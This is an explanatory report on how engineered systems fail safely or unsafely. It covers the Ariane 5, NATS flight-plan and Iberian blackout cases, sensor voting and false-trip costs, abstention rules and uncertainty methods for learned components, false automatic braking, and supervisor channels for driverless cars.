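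The designers had considered the danger of oversized numbers. They protected four of the seven variables at risk but left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the load on the processor. They believed those three were physically limited or had a large safety margin, which was reasonable for Ariane 4. Nobody tested the units with a simulated Ariane 5 trajectory, which would have exposed the mistake on the ground.

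An approximate orientation would have been more useful to the rocket than a clean shutdown. The board concluded that the units could have kept supplying their best estimates, and recommended that sensors not stop doing so. The alignment routine was useless by then, so the software could have stopped that calculation and continued the others. The active unit was not even fail-silent, because it sent out diagnostic data.

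### The UK air traffic control failure of 28 August 2023

NATS, the company that runs most of Britain's air traffic control, uses a computer system to process flight plans. The system extracts the British part of each flight's route and passes it to another system that supplies controllers with flight data. On 28 August 2023, a busy public holiday, the system's main processor and its backup both withdrew from service within about 20 seconds of receiving one flight plan.

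*Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel that the UK's Civil Aviation Authority appointed, reconstructs what happened. The plan, for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris Orly, followed all the rules. Eurocontrol, the European body that distributes flight plans, added waypoints (named positions along a route). The NATS processor found where the flight would enter UK airspace and then searched for the exit. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan, then reached Deauville in France, whose code is DVL.

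In the original plan, DVL meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. The processor accepted the match and calculated that the aircraft would leave UK airspace long before entering it. This was plainly wrong, so the software raised a critical exception and the processor disconnected itself. The backup took over, processed the same plan and disconnected for the same reason.

The two processors had separate rooms, power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. NATS and the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, told the panel that the backup was mainly meant for hardware and interface failures. The arrangement was sensible for those failures, but it gave no protection against a program error.

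The designers chose to have the system disconnect because wrong flight data could endanger aircraft. NATS states in its investigation report that the main processor "had not failed, but had acted as programmed". It had failed in Avizienis and colleagues' terms, but in the way its designers chose. Disconnecting protected the controllers from bad data, and the panel found no reported safety incidents resulting directly from the event.

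The wider aviation system, however, depended on the processor's speed. The processor normally handled about 700 to 800 flight plans an hour at busy times, while staff could enter only about 60 an hour by hand. Controllers had four hours of stored flight data, but it grew less accurate as aircraft changed speed, route or height. NATS therefore restricted traffic, first to 360 flights an hour and eventually to 30.

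Restarting the processor didn't help, because of a second interaction, this time with the message system that fed it. That system kept each plan in a queue until the processor confirmed handling it. The processor disconnected before it could confirm the plan that triggered the exception, so whenever engineers restored the connection, the message system sent the same plan again and the processor disconnected again. The panel found that both systems were operating as their designers intended. Keeping an unconfirmed message is a sound way to avoid losing it, and disconnecting on a critical exception can be a sound way to avoid spreading bad data, but together these behaviors kept the service down.

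People and procedures added to the delay. The on-call engineer who had to do a full restart took an hour and a half to reach the site. Some regional airports learned of the problem from BBC News, and NATS did not contact the manufacturer until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimates that it found a solution within 30 minutes. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, nearly six hours after it had stopped, and the last traffic restrictions ended at 18:03.

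The CAA estimated that the failure affected over 700,000 passengers. About 300,000 had their flights cancelled, about 95,000 had delays of more than three hours, and at least 300,000 had shorter delays. The panel could not confirm the exact number because the airlines declined to share their passenger lists. The panel put the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. One disabled passenger, stranded in Portugal without proper seating, was in considerable pain by the time she returned.

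The panel argued that the processor should have quarantined the one plan it couldn't handle and continued with the others. NATS disagreed, saying that the software couldn't tell whether one plan or many were affected, and that the exception stopped the software from completing the checks needed to remove the plan from the queue. The manufacturer added that losing a plan could corrupt later messages that updated it. These difficulties are real, because a controller must not be left without data on an approaching aircraft.

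Later evidence supports the panel, because it shows that quarantine was possible, at least for this plan. In June 2024, NATS tested the original 2018 version of the software and found that it would have sent the same plan to staff for manual processing and continued processing the others. That version had a separate check for nonsensical results, which NATS had not known about. The manufacturer left the check out when it rewrote much of the software in 2021.

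### The Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

Continental Spain and Portugal lost power just after 12:33 on 28 April 2025. In March 2026, ENTSO-E, the association of Europe's electricity transmission operators, published a 49-member expert panel's findings on the blackout (ENTSO-E, 2026). The panel attributed it to a combination of factors rather than a single cause. It found that voltage rose, generators disconnected, and their disconnection raised the voltage further.

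The process depends on reactive power, the part of an alternating current's power that moves back and forth between equipment instead of doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power tends to lower the local voltage, while equipment that supplies it tends to raise the voltage. Long transmission lines supply it when lightly loaded, so voltage often rises when less power flows through them.

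Generators disconnect at high voltage to protect their equipment from damage. This is usually harmless to the grid, since other generators can replace the lost output. But many Spanish generators were also absorbing reactive power. According to Power Magazine, each disconnection removed some of that absorption, which raised the voltage further and caused more generators to disconnect.

The slides of ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026) give most of the sequence below. Two times come from trade publications: Power Magazine for the failure of the last link, and Digital Substation for the full blackout.

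| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar generation disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | 928 MW of wind and solar generation disconnects across five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and Spain and Portugal lose step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco are out |
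| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France, the last connection, fails |
| 12:33:29 | Full blackout |

A simplified calculation shows why such a cascade can seem harmless and then suddenly become dangerous. If each disconnection causes *k* more on average, and *k* is below 1, one disconnection leads to 1/(1 − *k*) in total. That is two if *k* is 0.5 and ten if *k* is 0.9. If *k* reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the cascade may continue until few generators are left. In a real grid, *k* changes from second to second, depending partly on how close the voltage is to the level at which generators disconnect.

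Spain's 400-kilovolt network had an upper voltage limit of 435 kilovolts, compared with 420 in Portugal, which left little room below the voltages at which generators were set to disconnect. Many renewable generators also ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power changed with their output and did not respond to voltage. Conventional power stations were supposed to help control the voltage, but ENTSO-E found their support ineffective. Shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power, could have helped, but operators had to switch them by hand, and only about 58% of their capacity was in use at 12:32.

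Two protective measures worked as intended but did not stop the collapse. Earlier that day, operators had damped oscillations in the grid, partly by changing the flows of power, but this lightened the load on the lines and raised the voltage. During the cascade, automatic load shedding disconnected customers. Load shedding helps when generation is too low and the frequency is falling, but this blackout began with excess voltage, and disconnecting customers tends to raise the voltage further by lightening the load on the lines.

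The grid had also passed its usual safety check. According to Digital Substation, the operators' calculations had shown throughout the morning that it was "N-1 secure", meaning it could survive the loss of any one element. Like the car makers' assumption of a single fault, this check is of little use for predicting what happens when one cause produces several losses in quick succession.

Some of the generators did not fail as designed, however. ENTSO-E found that many protection settings either departed from the applicable requirements or did not match the needs of the system. Departures from the requirements are component problems that better inspection could find, but settings that meet the requirements and still do not match the system's needs call for different requirements.

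T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel attributed some of the early disconnections to overvoltage protection but couldn't establish the cause of most of them. According to pv magazine, the panel still couldn't explain some disconnections in its final report because data were missing. The feedback between voltage and disconnections is therefore better established than the reason each generator disconnected. The final report leaves liability to national authorities.

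The role of renewable energy is also disputed. Damián Cortinas, ENTSO-E's president, said the problem was voltage control, not renewables (PV Tech, *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*, 2026). The findings mostly support him, because a fixed power factor is a control rule that operators can change, and conventional power stations also did too little to control voltage. But many renewable generators on the Spanish grid operated under that rule, so their share of the supply affected how the grid behaved that day.

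The grid needed more of its generators to stay connected through a brief overvoltage and keep absorbing reactive power. The panel's 22 recommendations include a review of protection settings, stronger requirements for generators to ride through high voltage, and active voltage control in place of fixed power factors. Staying connected for longer would put some equipment at greater risk, so the right setting depends on both how much stress a generator can take and what the grid needs.

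### Safe only if the rest is healthy

In all three cases, designers chose a response that was safe if the rest of the system was working. Shutting down an inertial unit is safe if the other one works, and disconnecting a generator is safe if others can carry the load and hold the voltage. But the conditions that triggered the first shutdown also affected the part meant to compensate for it, which responded the same way. The San Francisco blackout, which brought many driverless cars to a stop at once, raises the same problem for vehicles.

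The two inertial units failed from a shared cause, as did the two flight-plan processors, and in each pair the first failure did not damage the second unit. In Spain, by contrast, each disconnection made the next more likely, which engineers call a cascading failure. Running different software in a backup can protect it from an error in the main unit, but running different software in each power station would not stop a cascade if they all still disconnected at the same voltage.

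NATS uses diverse software in its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, but told the panel that it is expensive to develop, integrate and check for safety. Neither NATS nor its manufacturer knew of any other air traffic service that used diverse software for flight plans. NATS estimated that matching 80% of the processor's capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff during the busiest seven months and cost £10.75 million a year. The panel agreed that this was not justified.

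A cheaper remedy is to limit how much of a system shuts down when an error occurs. The Ariane units could have abandoned one useless calculation, and the flight-plan processor could have set aside one plan. This requires designers to separate the parts well enough that an error in one does not make the others' output doubtful. If a processor's whole memory may be corrupt, setting aside one flight plan does not make it safe to process the rest.

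The same cases help settle the disagreement between component and system analysis. A range check would have saved the rocket. The specification required the flight-plan processor to handle duplicate waypoints, but the manufacturer missed that logic when writing the code. Reliability engineers can fairly say that ordinary component work, done properly, would have prevented both events.

But correcting one trigger doesn't change how the system responds to others. NATS's processor had handled more than 15 million flight plans before it received one with the combination of six features that caused the failure, and another unexpected combination could still have stopped both copies of the processor. The panel therefore welcomed the CAA's plan to check that the repair could also handle unforeseen errors. The CAA has since confirmed that the responsible organisations have acted on all the review's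 recommendations.

The CAA, the regulator, did not audit the changes to the processor, largely because it judged that a failure would have little effect on safety. It was right about safety, but it gave little weight to the loss of airspace capacity. The panel recommended that the CAA give that loss more weight when deciding which systems to audit.

### Are tests of an AI model tests of safety?

Kroll and colleagues argue that AI developers are again mistaking a component's properties for the safety of the whole system. The "AUC" in their title stands for "area under the curve", a common measure of how well a model distinguishes between two classes of cases. They make the same criticism of benchmarks for fairness, bias, robustness and alignment. They say such tests are necessary but cannot establish safety on their own, because harm also depends on the people, organisations and other machines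 around the model.

One example is a model that selected patients for extra medical care, using past spending as a measure of how ill they were. Black patients in the United States spent less on care than white patients with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. A model could predict spending very accurately and still misdirect care, because the error is in the developers' choice of what it should predict.

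Boeing's 737 MAX is another example. Kroll and colleagues write that Boeing cited a subsystem's successful use in a military tanker as evidence that it would be safe in the new airliner. Pilots did not learn of important differences in the airliner's version, and fatal crashes followed. The Ariane engineers had made a similar mistake by relying on software that had worked well in an earlier rocket.

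The argument also applies to backups. Suppose a hospital uses an AI model to draft prescriptions and a second copy of the same model to check them. The model might score 99% on a test of drug knowledge, but if it misreads an abbreviation, the second copy may make the same mistake and approve the wrong dose. If the hospital adds a filter that blocks every doubtful prescription, a change in the format of its records could cause the filter to block all prescriptions at once. Neither problem would show up in the model's test score.

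Developers can reasonably answer that they don't know every hospital that will use their model, and that the model is the part they can test before anyone installs it. Kroll and colleagues accept that such tests are needed. Their evidence is mostly cases that ended badly, so it shows that component tests can be insufficient but not how often.

They are right that a model causes harm through the system in which people use it, but they go too far when they reject questions about risk "from AI" itself. Some components are more dangerous than others, and one that can act in many unforeseen ways makes any system around it harder to control. A system-level analysis would need to include the model's behaviour as well as the hospital's.

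## When should a system give up, and what do false alarms cost?

A protective system can fail to act when there is danger, or it can shut something down when there is none, which engineers call a false trip. Making the system more sensitive usually means fewer missed dangers but more false trips.

*Calculation of PFD using RBD*, a set of lecture slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, describes a storage tank with one system that controls filling and a separate safety system with its own level sensor, logic unit and shutdown valve. If the control valve opens by mistake, the safety system should stop the flow before the tank overfills. A designer who sets the shutdown level at 85% full leaves plenty of time for the shutdown valve to close, but an ordinary large delivery may then stop the plant. At 97%, false trips are rare, but a slow valve may close too late.

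Designers can partly escape this trade by adding sensors and choosing how many must agree before the valve closes.

### Voting with one, two or three sensors

A level sensor that protects against overfilling may not be needed for years, so it can fail months before anyone notices. Engineers call this a dangerous undetected failure, and it stays hidden until technicians next test the sensor or the tank overfills.

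Let λ be the rate of these failures and *T* the time between tests. Suppose that λ is one in a million per hour and that technicians test the sensor once a year, so *T* is 8,760 hours. The chance that the sensor dies at some point in the year is then about λ*T*, or 0.0088. On average it dies halfway through, and stays dead for the remaining half. The chance that it doesn't work at the moment the tank needs it is therefore:

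one sensor: λ*T*/2 ≈ 0.0044

Now add a second sensor and let either one close the valve, a layout called "one out of two". Protection is lost only while both are dead. At time *t* after a test, the chance of that is about (λ*t*)², and averaging over the year gives:

one out of two: (λ*T*)²/3 ≈ 0.000026

That is about 170 times better than one sensor. With three sensors, of which two must agree, protection is lost when any two are dead. Three sensors make three possible pairs, so the chance is three times as high:

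two out of three: (λ*T*)² ≈ 0.000077

These figures leave out common-cause failures. If those make up 5% of all failures, they add 0.05 × λ*T*/2, or about 0.00022, however many sensors there are. The figure for one out of two rises almost tenfold, to about 0.00024, and the figure for two out of three rises to about 0.00029. In a similar exercise by Lundteigen and Rausand, where the share is 10%, common causes account for about 87% of the failures of a two-out-of-three system. The international standard's fuller formulas, reproduced in *SIL Calculations and use of IEC 61508 6* (2024), also include failures that the system detects and their repair time.

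The third sensor's value lies in preventing false trips, so justifying its cost takes a separate calculation. *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) explains why, using the example of two shutdown valves in the same pipe. Either valve can stop the flow in an emergency, so the second is a backup, but it also doubles the rate of false trips because either valve closing when it shouldn't stops the flow.

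The same goes for sensors. If each gives a false signal at rate *s*, a plant with one sensor trips falsely at rate *s*, and a plant that trips on a signal from either of two sensors does so at rate 2*s*. A plant that requires signals from two out of three sensors trips falsely only if a second sensor gives a false signal before technicians have repaired the first. Any of the three can be the first, at a combined rate of 3*s*, and the chance that one of the other two follows within the repair time *R* is about 2*sR*. The false trip rate is therefore about 6*s*²*R*, plus the rate of false signals that have a common cause.

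The last column of the table uses invented figures: ten false signals per million hours for each sensor, a 24-hour repair time, and a 5% common-cause share.

| Layout | Fails on demand, independent failures | Fails on demand, 5% common cause | Average time between false trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 0.0044 | 0.0044 | 11 years |
| One out of two | 0.000026 | 0.00024 | 6 years |
| Two out of three | 0.000077 | 0.00029 | About 220 years |

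A system that shuts down when two of its three sensors detect an overfill misses real overfills about 15 times less often than a single sensor, and shuts down needlessly about 20 times less often. Using two sensors and requiring both to agree would prevent false shutdowns about as well, but it would miss real overfills twice as often as a single sensor, because the shutdown could be blocked if either sensor failed.

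Better self-testing can also cause false trips. Ye notes that designers sometimes make a system trip when a sensor detects its own dangerous fault. This keeps the plant from running unprotected, but it also stops the plant when the tank isn't overfilling.

### What a false trip costs

Ye lists three consequences of false trips. First, the plant loses production. Second, people have to investigate and restart it, which gives them chances to make mistakes. Third, operators stop trusting the protection and may bypass it. The third is probably the most serious, because a bypassed system misses every real danger. Ye gives this as a reason to limit false trips but provides no measurements of how often it happens.

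Even if operators bypass the one-out-of-two system for only one day a year, the tank is unprotected for 1/365 of the time, or 0.0027, which is about 11 times the 0.00024 that the designers calculated. Lundteigen and Rausand calculate a similar case in which technicians disconnect both sensors for a month to repair one of them while the plant keeps running. Averaged over many years, this adds about 0.0015 to the chance of failing on demand, nearly 60 times the figure for two independent sensors.

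IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, requires designers to state the highest acceptable rate of false trips. According to Ye, engineers often neglect this requirement, partly because the standards class false trips as "safe failures" and give no formula for them. A false trip is safe for the tank, which can't overfill with its valve shut, but what the operators do next may not be safe.

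### Chow's rule

A system needs a rule for how strong the evidence of danger should be before it gives up, and voting formulas don't provide one. For a classifier, a program that assigns its input to one of several classes, the standard rule comes from C. K. Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970.

Let *p* be the probability that the classifier's best answer is wrong, *E* the cost of an error, and *A* the cost of abstaining. Giving the answer costs *pE* on average. Abstaining costs *A* every time. The classifier should therefore abstain when:

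*p* > *A*/*E*

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a two-class example in which *A*/*E* is 0.2. The classifier should answer only if one class has a probability above 0.8. It should answer whether that probability is 0.88 or 0.96, so a method only needs to determine which side of the threshold a case falls on.

Suppose an automated car on a motorway classifies an object ahead as a plastic bag. In this example, with invented values, driving into a solid object causes 1,000 units of harm. Abstaining means slowing down and pulling over, which causes 5 units of harm from the delay and the small risk that another car hits this one. The car should therefore abstain when the probability that the object is solid is above 5/1,000, or 0.5%. If the probability of a bag is 99%, driving on causes 10 units of harm on average, so the car should pull over.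 If it is 99.8%, driving on causes 2 units on average, so the car should continue.

On a stretch with no hard shoulder, the car would have to stop in its lane. If that costs 50 units, the threshold rises to 5%, and a 99% probability is enough to drive on. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) covers this case with a version of the rule that lets the cost of abstaining vary with the input.

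The two possible errors also do different amounts of harm. Braking hard for a bag might do 20 units of harm, and hitting a solid object 1,000. If *q* is the probability that the object is solid, the expected harm is 1,000*q* for driving on, 20(1 − *q*) for braking hard, and 5 for pulling over. Driving on has the least expected harm when *q* is below 0.5%, and braking hard has the least when *q* is above 75%. Between those values, the car should pull over.

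*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. The objection matters most when errors are very harmful. If the classifier reports 99.8% confidence for objects like this one but is right only 98% of the time, the expected loss from driving on is 20 units instead of 2, and the car continues when it should have pulled over.

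### Why learned components are hard to silence

When a neural network misidentifies an object, the processor has usually done every multiplication correctly, so a self-checking pair running two copies of the network would find no mismatch.

The wrong answer also looks like a correct one. A typical network trained to recognise cars, cyclists and pedestrians gives those three classes probabilities that add up to 100%, whatever the camera is pointing at. It might label a horse "cyclist, 96%", and a range check would accept that output because its format and values are valid.

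The only remaining evidence is the network's 96% confidence, but its developers adjusted the network to give sensible probabilities for their training data, which had no horses. Confidence scores are therefore least reliable on unfamiliar inputs, where the system most needs them to decide whether to abstain.

Theory still gives engineers a reason to let such components abstain. If the new situation may differ from the training data in any way, the training data can't show which answers are correct there. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that any guarantee then requires either making assumptions about how the situation has changed or letting the component abstain in some cases. Engineers have three main methods for deciding when a component should abstain.

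### Selective prediction

In selective prediction, a model answers when its confidence is above a threshold and passes the other cases to a person or a backup. This works only if the errors are concentrated among the low-confidence answers.

Suppose a model classifies 100 images and gets 90 right. If it abstains on the 10 images it is least confident about, and those include 5 of its 10 errors, accuracy on the rest rises from 90% to 94%. Now suppose fog raises the number of errors to 40. If confidence is no longer related to correctness, the 10 dropped answers include about 4 errors, and accuracy stays at 60%. If the model tends to be more confident when it is wrong than when it is right, they might include only 2, and accuracy falls to 58%.

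*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports this pattern in models that analyse satellite images. The researchers degraded the images in steps of increasing severity, with effects such as cloud and motion blur, and had each model abstain on the 10% of predictions it was least confident in. As severity rose, the accuracy gained by abstaining shrank to zero, and for the most overconfident models abstaining lowered accuracy. The researchers conclude that in their experiments a model's own confidence couldn't reveal that the images had changed.

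*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found much the same with cancer images from a hospital system that had supplied none of the training data. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) describes the same experiments, including one on ordinary photographs with five levels of artificial corruption. As the corruption increased, the models fell further behind an ideal model that abstains on exactly the cases it would get wrong.

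Temperature scaling, a common correction, made confidence scores more accurate on average but didn't help the models choose when to abstain. It rescales all the scores together, so the same cases still rank lowest. Combining several separately trained networks did help, because it changed the ranking.

A model's confidence can also stay high when it has less information. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) tested Google's Gemini on questions about videos. Cutting the number of frames to a third changed its confidence only modestly. A car that uses confidence to decide when to give up would need a much larger drop when its camera is partly blocked.

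Training a model to abstain works better than adding a threshold afterwards. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) tested this on 18 tabular datasets, where models predicted a number and a range of likely values. It compared a version that had learned when to abstain with one that abstained whenever the range was too wide. Both initially answered about 70% of cases. When they were given unfamiliar cases from the extreme end of one variable, the median rise in abstention was 19 percentage points for the learned version and 5 for the other. Abstention rose more for the learned version on 15 of the 18 datasets.

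It abstained on 73% to 96% of the unfamiliar cases on three of them. That is good detection, but a system that abstains on most of its work has more or less stopped, and somebody has to take over. The test included no images, so it gives little indication of how a car's camera system would behave. Its design also can't show whether the advantage grows as the data become less familiar.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

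A separate monitor can look for signs that the whole situation has changed and the inputs no longer come from the distribution that produced the training data. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.

*Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies it to software that predicts where nearby road users will go. The monitor compares each prediction with what the road user then did, and raises an alarm when the pattern of errors changes. Errors also rise and fall in familiar traffic, for example between an empty road and a busy junction, so the method models two normal modes, one with low errors and one with high errors. With a single threshold, every busy junction might set off the alarm.

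Designers judge such a monitor by its delay in noticing a real change and by the average time between false alarms. As *Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (2026) notes, stricter control of false alarms often means later detection. A classic approximation, which goes back to the statistician Gary Lorden, shows by how much:

delay ≈ ln(*m*)/*D*

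Here *m* is the average number of readings between false alarms, and *D* measures how much each reading reveals about the change. If the average error rises by *d* standard deviations, *D* is *d*²/2.

Suppose that the monitor takes ten readings a second and the average error rises by one standard deviation, so *D* is 0.5. With one false alarm an hour, *m* is 36,000 and the delay is about 2.1 seconds. Allowing only one false alarm per 100 hours increases the delay to about 3.0 seconds. At 108 km/h, the car travels another 28 metres in the extra 0.9 seconds. This is a fairly good trade-off, since false alarms become 100 times rarer. But if the average error rises by only half a standard deviation, the delay at one false alarm an hour is about 8.4 seconds, and the car travels 250 metres before the monitor reacts.

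The monitor has another delay that changing the threshold can't remove. It can't measure a prediction's error until the pedestrian has moved, so a prediction for three seconds ahead takes three seconds to check. This makes it better suited to detecting that a car has entered a city with different driving habits than to stopping the car in time for the first pedestrian who moves unexpectedly.

### Conformal prediction

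Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that should contain the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. If the set is too large to act on, the system can abstain.

*Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) sets out the standard procedure. The designer takes *n* cases that the model didn't train on and scores each prediction by its distance from the truth. The scores are ranked from smallest to largest, and for an error rate α, the threshold is the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. With 99 pedestrians and an α of 10%, that is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 1.2 metres, the car draws a circle with that radius around each predicted position, and the next pedestrian will be inside it with a probability of at least 90%.

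The proof is short. If the new pedestrian comes from the same population as the other 99, the new error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The proof holds even for a bad model, but the circles will then be large. It does require exchangeability, meaning that the order of the cases, old and new, doesn't affect their joint probability. Pedestrians on a dry afternoon and on an icy night don't meet that condition.

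Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average, and *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) warns that it doesn't apply to subgroups. Suppose nine pedestrians in ten walk and the other uses a wheelchair. If the circles are right 94% of the time for those who walk but only 54% of the time for those who use wheelchairs, the average is still 90%. The rate also depends on which 99 cases the designer happened to collect, and typically varies by about three percentage points either way.

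Rahaman (2026), in *When Environments Shift*, writes that the guarantees "collapse" once conditions change, and proposes wider margins based on simulated variations of the environment. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, lessened the problem on standard collections of small images, but their method produced larger prediction sets. A car surrounded by larger circles has fewer places to go and may have to stop.

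Another approach corrects the threshold during use. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) does this for question answering. When the questions switched abruptly from one collection to another, a comparison method's error rate jumped, while the new method kept to its target. In a harsher test, the researchers replaced the confidence score with random noise half the time. The method still moved towards its target error rate, but it took longer and abstained more, because a system with poor information can avoid errors only by answering less.

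This method learns from feedback on its own choices. That does little harm when the mistakes are wrong answers to trivia questions, but it is unacceptable for a car, whose mistakes can cause collisions.

### Cars that brake for nothing

There is a large public record of cars that braked automatically when they didn't need to. From 2022 to 2026, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars for slowing suddenly on clear roads while Autopilot or another cruise control function was on. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), Tesla and the agency had received about 25,900 reports between them. Drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds, often on fast roads in sunshine with shadows on the surface. Most pressed the accelerator to override the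 braking.

NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026 without requiring any action, but it noted that closing the case did not establish that there was no defect. Some of the data were consistent with a link to Tesla's move in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates in early 2022, and the agency counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. The updates may well explain the fall. But complaints had also risen and fallen with news coverage, and some owners may have got used to the braking or stopped using cruise control.

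Emergency braking is more abrupt. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) covers about 295,000 Honda cars and only 475 reports, but three allege a crash. The summary mentions two reports of injury, while the agency's table lists three, with eight people hurt. Honda suggested some customers might not have understood the system's limits, and many owners said dealers couldn't reproduce the braking or had called it normal. These complaints can't be converted into a rate per mile. Still, the comparison with Tesla suggests that how hard a car brakes without cause matters more than how often.

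Heavy trucks have a worse record. NHTSA opened an investigation into Freightliner and Western Star trucks in 2023 and had gathered 24 reports of crashes, 13 of injuries and one of a death, according to Land Line's *Paccar recall gives automatic emergency braking skeptics fresh ammo*. Another Land Line article reports that some of the trucks stopped completely in a traffic lane and that the investigation was still open in November 2026. That month Paccar, a different manufacturer, recalled more than 6,000 trucks because their software could lose a setting and revert to a default. The default placed the radar too far to the left, so the truck might brake for an object in the next lane. Paccar knew of no injuries and estimated that 0.1% of the trucks had the defect.

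Regulators have to weigh false braking against the crashes that automatic braking prevents. The US rule in Federal Register's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024) requires new cars to brake automatically for vehicles and pedestrians. Some of its tests are at high speed or in the dark, and others check for false activation. In November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from 2029 to 2031. In its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, NHTSA reports that current systems struggle in those conditions and asks for data on false braking. Carmakers could pass more of the high-speed and dark tests by making the systems more sensitive, but that would also cause more false braking.

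Because real emergencies are rare, even a good system may brake falsely more often than correctly. Suppose that a driver meets an emergency once every 100,000 km, and that the system catches 95% of them but also brakes falsely once every 50,000 km. Over a million kilometres, it brakes correctly 9.5 times and falsely 20 times, so about two-thirds of its interventions are false. The driver may rightly conclude that the braking is usually wrong, and switch the system off or press the accelerator by reflex. Either response also prevents the system from helping in the 9.5 real emergencies it would have caught. None of the NHTSA documents measures how often drivers react this way.

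### The cost of giving up together

Every threshold in this section depends on a penalty for giving up that somebody fixed in advance. In the motorway example, the penalty for pulling over was 5 units because the other cars kept moving and the hard shoulder was free. If a sudden fog bank makes 200 cars pull over at once, the later ones have to stop in traffic lanes, where the penalty is 50. Chow's rule would put their threshold at 5% instead of 0.5%, and many of those cars should have kept going slowly. But a car can't tell from its own cameras how many others are about to stop.

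An average false-alarm rate doesn't show whether the alarms happen at the same time. If 1,000 cars each have one false alarm per 100 hours, the fleet averages ten an hour. Ten stopped cars scattered across a city are a nuisance. But if a shared cause stopped all 1,000 cars at once every 100 hours, the average would be the same, and the cars could block the streets.

Other machines' choices can also make the probabilities unreliable. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) considers several machines that keep safety margins around one another. When they update their margins, they start to move differently, and the data behind the original guarantee no longer describe them. The method accounts for this by treating the machines' reaction as another change in conditions, with a limit on its size. A company that runs a fleet could try to do the same for stopping,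 but it would need to know how the harm from stopping one more car rises with the number already stopped.

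## How does an autonomous vehicle reach a safe state?

An automated car whose driving system fails at motorway speed still has to be steered and braked until it stops. Something in the car must detect the fault, take control and choose a place to stop. Törngren and colleagues propose a two-channel design for this, similar to the automated vehicle with the separate Safe Halt system. The nominal channel does the normal driving. A much simpler supervisor channel monitors it and can do only the driving needed to stop the car.

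### One fault from detection to standstill

In this example, a driverless car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) in the motorway lane next to the hard shoulder when its path-planning program freezes. The timings below are invented, but the sequence follows the two-channel design.

| Time | Distance | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 m | The planner stops producing new paths, and the car continues along the last one |
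| 0.2 s | 6 m | The supervisor detects that updates are missing |
| 0.3 s | 9 m | A switch disconnects the nominal channel and connects the supervisor to the brakes and steering |
| 0.3 to 15.3 s | 9 to 234 m | The car turns on its hazard lights, brakes at 2 m/s² and moves onto the shoulder |
| 15.3 s | 234 m | The car is stationary and applies its parking brake |
| Afterwards | 234 m | The car contacts the operating company for help |

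The supervisor has no time to start up and assess the traffic after a fault occurs. In Törngren and colleagues' design, it therefore analyses the traffic and plans a safe manoeuvre throughout the trip, although its commands have no effect until control switches to it. It also has some sensors of its own, so that one broken camera can't blind both channels. Its algorithms rely on explicit physical models because these are easier for engineers to check than a neural network. Using different methods in the two channels also reduces the risk that one design error disables both.

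The supervisor uses two kinds of check to detect faults. Internal checks monitor the nominal channel for problems such as error flags, missing messages, or a gap between the car's planned and actual paths. External checks monitor the traffic and compare the estimated risk over the next few seconds with a fixed maximum. If the car is following a lorry far too closely, something is probably wrong even when every internal signal is normal.

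Risk can be high even when the car isn't faulty, for example because another driver has cut in. In that case the nominal channel should respond, since it has better information about the traffic, and the supervisor should take over only if the nominal channel doesn't respond. Without this division of work, the two channels might react differently to the same event.

The supervisor can fail too. It may send the nominal channel a regular "live signal", and if the signal ends, the nominal channel stops the car itself. The car then ends its trip because it no longer has a backup, even though it can still drive. Designers can avoid this by duplicating the supervisor, at extra cost.

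Törngren and colleagues had not built the system when they described it. They are confident that the supervisor can respond to broken hardware and program errors in the nominal channel, but much less sure that it can correct for the limits of perception, such as when the nominal channel never recognises a pedestrian. A simpler and more cautious set of sensors might catch some of these cases, but it might also make the car brake for things that aren't there.

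### The last moment to switch

The two-channel car extends Simplex, a design that the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001. In Simplex, a complex, high-performance controller runs the machine while a simple, verified controller serves as a backup. A monitor switches between them when necessary. Engineers call the general approach runtime assurance because it relies on monitoring the complex controller while it runs rather than proving it correct in advance.

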